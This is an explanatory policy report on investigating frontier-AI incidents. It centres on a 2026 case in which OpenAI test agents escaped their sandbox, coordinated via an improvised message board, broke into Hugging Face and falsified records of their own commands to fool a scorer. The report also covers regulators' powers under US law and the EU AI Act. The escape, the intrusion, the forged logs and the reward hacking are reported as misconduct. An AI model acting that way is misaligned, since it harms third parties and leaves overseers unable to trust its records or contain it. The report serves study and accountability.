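Investigators should not use Heron to read the logs in its own case, nor a closely related model that might share its faults. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them, and warns that a misaligned model could sabotage such tools. A competitor's model would be more independent, but the company would object to sending a rival its internal records. Investigators could instead run a downloadable model on their own computers. It would probably be less capable than the best closed models, so they would have to test it carefully on known cases before relying on it.

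## The OpenAI–Hugging Face inquiries as a test

Heron is fictional, but investigators faced many of the same problems in a real case in the summer of 2026. In July, during internal tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack, hundreds of AI agents (separate running copies of a model) reached the internet, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests but had intended the agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained limited internal data, four private code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's systems.

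OpenAI investigated itself and invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behavior. State and federal officials then began inquiries of their own.

### From the first signs to the Senate

Most of the dates up to July 25 come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write their first known stray file to an internal server that supplies software packages |
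| May 12 | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file, which starts an improvised message board |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
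| July 4–5 | The agents' activity brings the server down, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which nobody has yet linked to OpenAI |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI investigates a new alert, finds the link, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public |
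| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | METR and Redwood Research agree terms with OpenAI and begin work |
| July 31 | The leaders of a House subcommittee write to OpenAI |
| August 4 | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve evidence |
| August 24 | Alabama's attorney general announces a subpoena |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
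| September | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley send separate sets of questions, due September 24 and October 1 |

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognize the problem before the attack: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up OpenAI's report as an account of signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

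The June 27 alert is the most troubling of these. Responders had already found that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. Either the responders' findings did not reach those leaders in eight days, or they did and nobody saw their importance. OpenAI has not said which, and says it is still reviewing its response.

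### An outside inquiry on OpenAI's terms

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, at the company's invitation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The three took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyze the evidence.

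They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. All other questions were out of scope, including how well the company's safeguards worked, how extensive the security damage was, how well OpenAI investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also could not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

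OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. The period included the June 27 decision to let the test continue, but the questions did not cover that decision. The period excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems up to July 19.

The investigators had roughly the grey-box access described in the previous section. They read more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each set of data. They also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out the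 kind of reconstruction UK AISI did with Mythos 5.

### How the evidence grew

The inquiry would have reached weaker conclusions if it had ended with the two-day visit OpenAI first planned. According to the timeline in Redwood Research's copy of the report, the investigators began with about 80 selected transcripts, received about 200 more, and got the full message board late on the last day of that visit. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions.

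On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI decided to continue with the existing data, saying that the rest would take substantial time to assemble. During a second visit, the investigators estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and put the figure at about 30%. It then used a simple search to collect about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited them back for a third visit.

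On that visit they learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception, run on the smaller set, had missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry twice when it had no legal duty to. But the investigators discovered the gap only because they had checked whether their evidence was complete, and they needed OpenAI's agreement to fill it.

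Their final check was to pick 100 messages at random and look for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent in their collection, leaving one unexplained. Suppose that agents missing from the collection had in fact written 5% of all messages. The chance of finding at most one such message in a sample of 100 would be:

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.037

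That is less than 4%, so the collection probably included the agents behind more than 95% of the messages. The missing 10% or so of activity mentioned in the previous section came mostly from gaps in these agents' transcripts, some of which ended early. The calculation also assumes that the AI tools traced the messages correctly.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards.

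The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks soon worked out the codes another way. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not help them.

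Agents often wrote that the attack was unethical or beyond their task, and then joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human. They found between three and six, but none of these agents warned a human.

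At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records that showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Where the agents explained the purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But better forgeries would be harder to spot, and the investigators say they cannot rule out having missed some.

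A further reason for caution was that they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Sol made mistakes that they took some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

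The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by Sol, but are not confident they would have noticed any. They say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That is a fair reason to use AI, but a weaker reason to use a model that took part in the attack.

Even with this help, six days was not enough time. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts but had no time to absorb much of what three of them found, including one for attempts to evade security monitoring. They also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on July 12, though someone at OpenAI presumably could.

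OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It let the investigators publish thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained. The investigators say that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that, when drafting and agreeing redactions, they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, but a tester with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about this.

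### Where OpenAI's report agrees and differs

The two reports agree on the main events, the models responsible and the importance of the impossible tasks. OpenAI adds some useful figures. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

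(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also covers much that was off limits to the outside team, such as the earlier warnings, the attack on its own systems, its response and the model's training. It found that over the course of one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Training had sometimes rewarded this. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original instead and was rewarded for it.

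The most important disagreement is about falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like these. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record. If they use the same transcripts, either OpenAI's statement is wrong or the company missed what the outside team found. This matters because OpenAI plans to rely more on monitors that read such records.

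The reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes agents looking for answers to steal, while the outside team thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to the outside team's view, since it describes agents that kept attacking days after they had the right code. If the agents only wanted answers, OpenAI could solve much of the problem by keeping answers out of reach, but it would need a different remedy for agents that already have the answer and are trying to make it look legitimate.

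OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. Its own data from training give some reason to doubt this. Serious unauthorized communication between agents rose sharply over the same training run, and several OpenAI researchers told the outside team that the models had been making improvised message boards since at least May.

Some of the most reassuring claims in OpenAI's report have had no outside check. The company says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says the instructions and software it uses in its products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. These may be real improvements, but OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behavior after it knew what had happened, so their success on this incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different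 one. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

### Why the law did not clearly require a report

California's SB 53 was the only one of three similar state laws in force in July. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the FRONTIER Act, including a model's deception of its developer, but it counts unauthorized access to weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury.

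According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason rules out most of the list, because nobody was reported hurt and a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But KQED's summary leaves out deception, which can count even if nobody is hurt, and overstates the exception for evaluations. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws and was not designed to make a model deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably did not apply.

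It is harder to say whether the agents' conduct met the rest of the definition of deception. They falsified records of their own commands, and the law names a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, which is not a safety control, and that breaking through a network barrier is not deception. If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its deadline was August 4. If it learned of the deception only from the outside team's revised report of August 19, the deadline was September 3.

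A report would not have informed the public anyway, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often developers' models have escaped control without the companies disclosing it. OpenAI did disclose this incident, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that the work is not finished because AI keeps changing.

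Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 requires large developers to send officials regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could have alerted the state to the spring's warning signs if OpenAI had assessed the signs as a catastrophic risk. But the company's leaders did not understand the signs at the time, so a summary probably would not have included them.

New York and Illinois have shortened the reporting deadline without broadening the definition of an incident. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident. Illinois enacted SB 315 in early July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely tracks the definitions in the other two laws. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the law's reporting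 deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives its start date and notes that it requires outside audits starting in 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
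| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

If a similar attack happened in 2027, a developer could therefore argue on much the same grounds in all three states that it had nothing to report. New York's law does let its new office consider further reporting requirements, which might close the gap there. An Illinois auditor might find weaknesses in a company's testing, but only in a yearly review.

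The EU's duty to report serious incidents probably did not cover the main model either. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. The duty is more likely to have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was launching it around the time of the attack. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it caused a harm the Act lists, such as serious harm to property.

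Under the FRONTIER Act, which requires reports of loss of control even without injury, OpenAI would have had to report by about July 23, two days after it told the public. The Act might have made a bigger difference in June. If what responders learned on June 27 amounted to loss of control, a report would have been due on June 30, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face, and an official could then have asked why the test was still running.

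### The official inquiries

Federal and state officials relied on several different powers.

- **House subcommittee.** On July 31, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the security of its testing. Their letter was a request, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.
- **State attorneys general.** State attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) demanded on August 4 that the company preserve evidence. It warned that failing to do so could bring court sanctions if a lawsuit followed.
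- **Alabama.** Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which is a legal order to provide evidence. Steve Marshall, the attorney general, is investigating what he called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards."
- **Senate.** According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Hawley opened an inquiry through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He put 16 questions to Sam Altman. Blumenthal's separate letter asked about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on the independent investigators.

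Of these opening steps, only Alabama's subpoena compelled OpenAI to respond. A Senate subcommittee can usually issue a subpoena if a company ignores its questions, so even a letter puts some pressure on the company to answer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, can also compel companies to hand over documents, and it normally keeps its investigations confidential.

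The attorneys general asked for much of what the outside researchers could not examine. Their letter requests safety policies for any OpenAI evaluation, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, and records about any staff who were involved in these matters or knew about them. Such records might show who decided on June 27 that the test could continue, and whether anyone objected. The Iowa Attorney General, who led the coalition, also asked OpenAI not to punish employees for protected whistleblowing.

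But these officials have to fit the case into laws written for other purposes. The Iowa statement mentions consumer protection and data privacy. Those laws might apply if OpenAI misled its customers or exposed personal information. They are less suited to deciding whether it was reckless to restart a hacking test two days after a compromised server failed. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, which would make a privacy case harder unless it affected the data of Hugging Face's users.

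OpenAI had also begun wiping and rebuilding compromised machines on July 20, two weeks before the attorneys general told it to preserve evidence. It says it preserved some important files, and it could hardly have left the agents in control of its network until the attorneys general wrote. But an investigator with the power to act on the first day could have insisted on copies before the company wiped anything.

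The researchers had expertise and began work eight days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but had no power to demand evidence. Alabama had that power and used it almost four weeks later, two days before both reports came out. None of these inquiries began with both technical expertise and a legal right to the evidence.

### "Rogue" models and managers' decisions

People at OpenAI made most of the choices that led to the incident, though calling the agents "rogue" can make it sound like something that happened to the company. They trained a model to be highly persistent, gave it a test with impossible tasks, and let some agents work on those tasks far longer than customers' agents can. They connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared server. They let the test continue on June 27 and restarted testing on July 7 after repairs, which the agents got around within a day.

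The critics' questions in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) are mostly about these choices. The critics ask why security was not better, and why OpenAI did not stop the test and pause training once it knew of the message board. They also ask why OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to the Hugging Face attack. A 91-page report on how agents behaved can still leave readers not knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that page count, and 37 pages for OpenAI's own report.

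There is a good case for studying the agents anyway. A company that looked only at its managers' mistakes might build a stronger barrier and keep training models that look for ways around it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. One badly configured server can't explain that many incidents. Other companies can also learn more from knowing why agents joined an attack they had described as unethical than from knowing which OpenAI employee ignored an alert.

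Research on AI behavior can also raise questions about management. OpenAI studied the agents' transcripts and discovered that training had rewarded them for getting around restrictions. An investigator who could follow the evidence would next have asked who designed the rewards, who checked them and whether anyone had noticed the pattern before July. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue those questions because their agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training.

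METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. With that access, investigators could give the same model solvable tasks and see whether it still joined a message board. They could also compare versions saved before and after the flawed rewards. OpenAI says it moved its copies of the main model into restricted storage, so these experiments may still be possible if the company allows them or someone can require them.

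## What an investigator must be able to compel

OpenAI could have refused the terms on which the researchers examined its agents. An official investigator needs powers that work even when a company refuses. The table lists seven such powers and shows how far officials in the European Union and the United States had them in December 2026. The EU column draws on *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act, and on *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets the procedure.

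| Power | EU, for general-purpose models | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes, by subpoena, if the subject falls within the agency's authority |
| Preserve evidence | No express power | General duty to keep evidence for a foreseeable lawsuit |
| Test the model | Yes, including its weights and code | No federal law written for the purpose |
| Enter premises | No express power | Usually only with a warrant |
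| Question staff | No express power | Yes, by subpoena, but staff can refuse to incriminate themselves |
| Set the scope | Yes, within a stated purpose | Yes, within the agency's authority |
| Hold a system still | Yes, if the danger is urgent and the developer seems to have broken the Act | By court order, or with borrowed powers such as export controls |

### Documents, and evidence that disappears

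Officials who cannot demand documents can read only what a company chooses to give them. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents to the EU after their models broke into outside organizations. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

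An official who dislikes a company could abuse this power by demanding everything in the hope of finding something wrong. Even an honest demand for all of a small developer's messages could occupy its staff for months. Article 91 therefore requires officials to state the purpose of a request, the information they want, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The company's lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

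A weakness of precise requests is that officials have to know what to ask for. Investigators who asked Heron's developer for "the test results" might receive only the score of 22%. They should first request an inventory that lists the versions of Heron, the tests the company ran on each, where it keeps its logs, and when it will delete them.

Article 91 also applies only to the developer. Heron's customer, who has the best evidence, and the company that rents out the servers could both ignore a request under it. An investigator needs to be able to require them to answer too.

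Investigators must be able to make a developer preserve records before they demand anything else, because logs may expire while officials are still drafting a request. US law punishes anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, but routine scheduled deletion involves no intent to obstruct.

An order to keep everything can invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by news publishers against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deliberately deleted. The obligation lasted until late September. An AI authority could limit the damage by naming in its order the model, dates and types of record to be kept. The authority should need a separate demand to read the material,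 and the order should lapse after a few weeks if no demand follows.

### Access to the model

Officials who cannot test a model themselves have to rely on the developer's tests, even if they doubt them. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough to tell. The Office can also run one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

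The procedural regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under it, access may cover the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Investigators would need this last ability to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested. Access may also include everything the developer's own employees can do. A developer cannot satisfy a request for access with a connection so slow or restricted that it ruins the evaluation.

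The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. A developer that could read officials' questions would learn what they suspected, and could train the model to give better answers. But with the logs off, the company could not tell whether an official had used an unguarded model to plan a cyberattack, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own record. A sealed log that a court could open after a complaint would protect both sides.

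Extra copies of the weights are more dangerous. Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer, and a 5% chance of stealing it from a government laboratory that holds a copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

These figures are invented, but any second copy adds risk, and more so if the second holder has worse security. Even expert agencies lose secrets. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking method that had leaked from the NSA.

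Investigators can usually work on the developer's servers, in a space its staff cannot watch, and take away results instead of the weights. To be sure the company had not swapped the model, they would need to check the hash of the weights and start the servers themselves. A separate copy of the weights makes sense only if they have reason to think the company would tamper with its own.

Outside experts also remember the secrets they learn during an investigation. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's ownership, staff and contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That is a short period in a field where developers and evaluators hire from the same small group of people. The Commission must also assess the expert's security procedures, although the regulation sets no minimum standard for them. A developer may object to the choice of expert.

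### Premises and staff

If investigators cannot enter a building, they have to accept the company's description of what is inside. Entry is less useful in AI than in many other industries, because a model often runs in a data center that belongs to another company, perhaps in another country. Inspectors would still learn things from a visit that no document would show, such as whether staff follow the rules on who may handle the weights. Kwon and Casper give the example of nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

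In competition cases, EU inspectors can enter offices, copy records and seal rooms overnight. The Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention inspections, although the AI Office may have wider powers over finished products such as chatbots. A surprise inspection can frighten investors and expose unrelated projects even if the company did nothing wrong. The usual safeguard is to have a judge approve the search in advance and limit it to named places and records.

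The same articles don't mention interviews with staff. An engineer can often quickly say which log is incomplete or who overruled a warning, while an investigator with only documents might never find out. But an official could use an interview to bully a junior employee or extract secrets unrelated to the case. Employees therefore need to know the subject in advance, have a lawyer who represents them and not the company, and get a transcript. The company's lawyer should not sit in on every interview, since managers would learn who had said what.

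### Scope, and holding a system still

Whoever sets the scope of an investigation can limit what it finds, as OpenAI did through its conditions for METR and Redwood Research. An EU request for access must state its purpose and reasons, so officials who found an unrelated problem would probably have to make a new request. This is a reasonable check on overreach if a new request takes days, but a serious obstacle if it takes months.

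The division of work between authorities could also restrict an investigation's scope. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's split of enforcement between national bodies and the AI Office may delay action against an AI agent. If a Spanish company built an agent on Heron, the AI Office would oversee Heron, but a national authority would normally oversee the agent. An investigator would need evidence from both the Spanish company and Heron's developer to learn which caused a failure.

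Investigators also need the system to stay the same while they study it. The cheapest way is to make the developer keep an exact copy of the model, with its prompts and tools, while customers go on using newer versions. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up:

10^12 × 2 = 2 × 10^12 bytes

This is 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. An authority could reasonably demand a copy on the first day of every investigation.

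An order that stops people from using the model is much more drastic. If it could last as long as the inquiry, officials could ban a product by never finishing the inquiry. They should have to show evidence of danger, meet a short deadline, and persuade an independent reviewer before they extend the order.

The EU regulation provides only part of this. The Commission may order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears, on first inspection, to show a breach of the Act. The regulation does not limit how long the order can last. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain.

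Most other laws cover less. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified what the company must preserve or when it may restart the system.

### Rights, fines and the EU's first requests

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these "requests," but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to settlements in competition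 law, and warns that vague commitments would suggest to developers that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

*Article 94*, as reproduced by Springlex, gives developers the rights in an earlier EU law on product safety. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to challenge it, and normally hear the company first. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, but cannot show the company the confidential parts. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings pause it.

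Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the Act, refusing a measure, withholding or falsifying information, or blocking an evaluation. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

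The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Christoph calculates that a 3% fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be over €9 billion. But a developer that had spent billions on training and sold almost nothing would face a fine of at most €15 million for refusing to show officials its model, and it might prefer to pay. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could increase for every day of refusal, but it gives the Commission only the power to fine.

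The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. By September 1, the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

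Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the AI Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission had not opened a formal case by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies.

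Either case would have to settle whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk, despite the Act's exemption for research.

### Constitutional and secrecy limits in the United States

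An American investigator would usually begin with an *administrative subpoena*, a demand for evidence that an agency issues without first asking a judge. The Supreme Court set an easy test for these in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must be reasonably specific, and the information must be relevant. Officials do not need evidence of a crime. But if a company refuses, the agency normally must ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which can take months.

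Entering a building is harder because the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches also protects businesses, so inspectors usually need a warrant. Closely regulated industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let police inspect vehicle junkyards without a warrant. Such a law must serve a substantial public interest, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also tell owners what to expect and limit when, where and how inspectors search.

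*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow this exception is. Police in Los Angeles could demand a hotel's guest records on the spot, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, and noted that it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

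It is unclear whether frontier AI would be the fifth. The government could argue that a model able to help someone make a pathogen is a clear danger to the public, which the Court said hotels are not. But courts also look for extensive existing regulation, and American frontier developers face little. A detailed permit law would strengthen the government's case. Until a court decides, Congress would be wise to require warrants and make them quick to obtain. For a routine inspection, a judge can approve a warrant based on a reasonable inspection plan, without evidence that the company broke the law.

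In *Patel*, the Court also said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard a hotel's records until a hearing. An AI authority could similarly preserve evidence by freezing a developer's logs, so that the company could not delete them while it challenged the demand for them. Officials would not read the logs until a judge had ruled.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a developer cannot hide a log by emailing it to a lawyer. But a developer could have its lawyers run the whole internal inquiry and then claim that the interview notes and conclusions are privileged. Courts do not always accept such claims. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar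 report even without a lawsuit. An AI law could require every developer to write a factual account of a serious incident, and privilege would be hard to claim over that account.

The right against self-incrimination belongs to people, not companies. OpenAI could not use it to withhold company records, but an engineer who feared prosecution could refuse to answer questions. A prosecutor can override the refusal by granting immunity, which bars the government from using the answers, or evidence derived from them, against the witness. Immunity makes it difficult to prosecute the witness later, but it may be worth granting if investigators mainly want to know why a model escaped.

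A company generally cannot refuse to comply with a subpoena just because it covers trade secrets. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets the government had promised to protect. But punishing the leaker or compensating the company would not recover stolen model weights.

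### Witnesses and the OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company called this a breach of trust, said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," and gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

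The three deny misconduct. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' open letter of October 8 said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter, addressed to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, also said that how the company talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

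Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy said. Both sides might be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company assigned. METR had just investigated OpenAI at the company's invitation. Either way, an employee who reads about Korbak may hesitate to answer the next investigator's questions.

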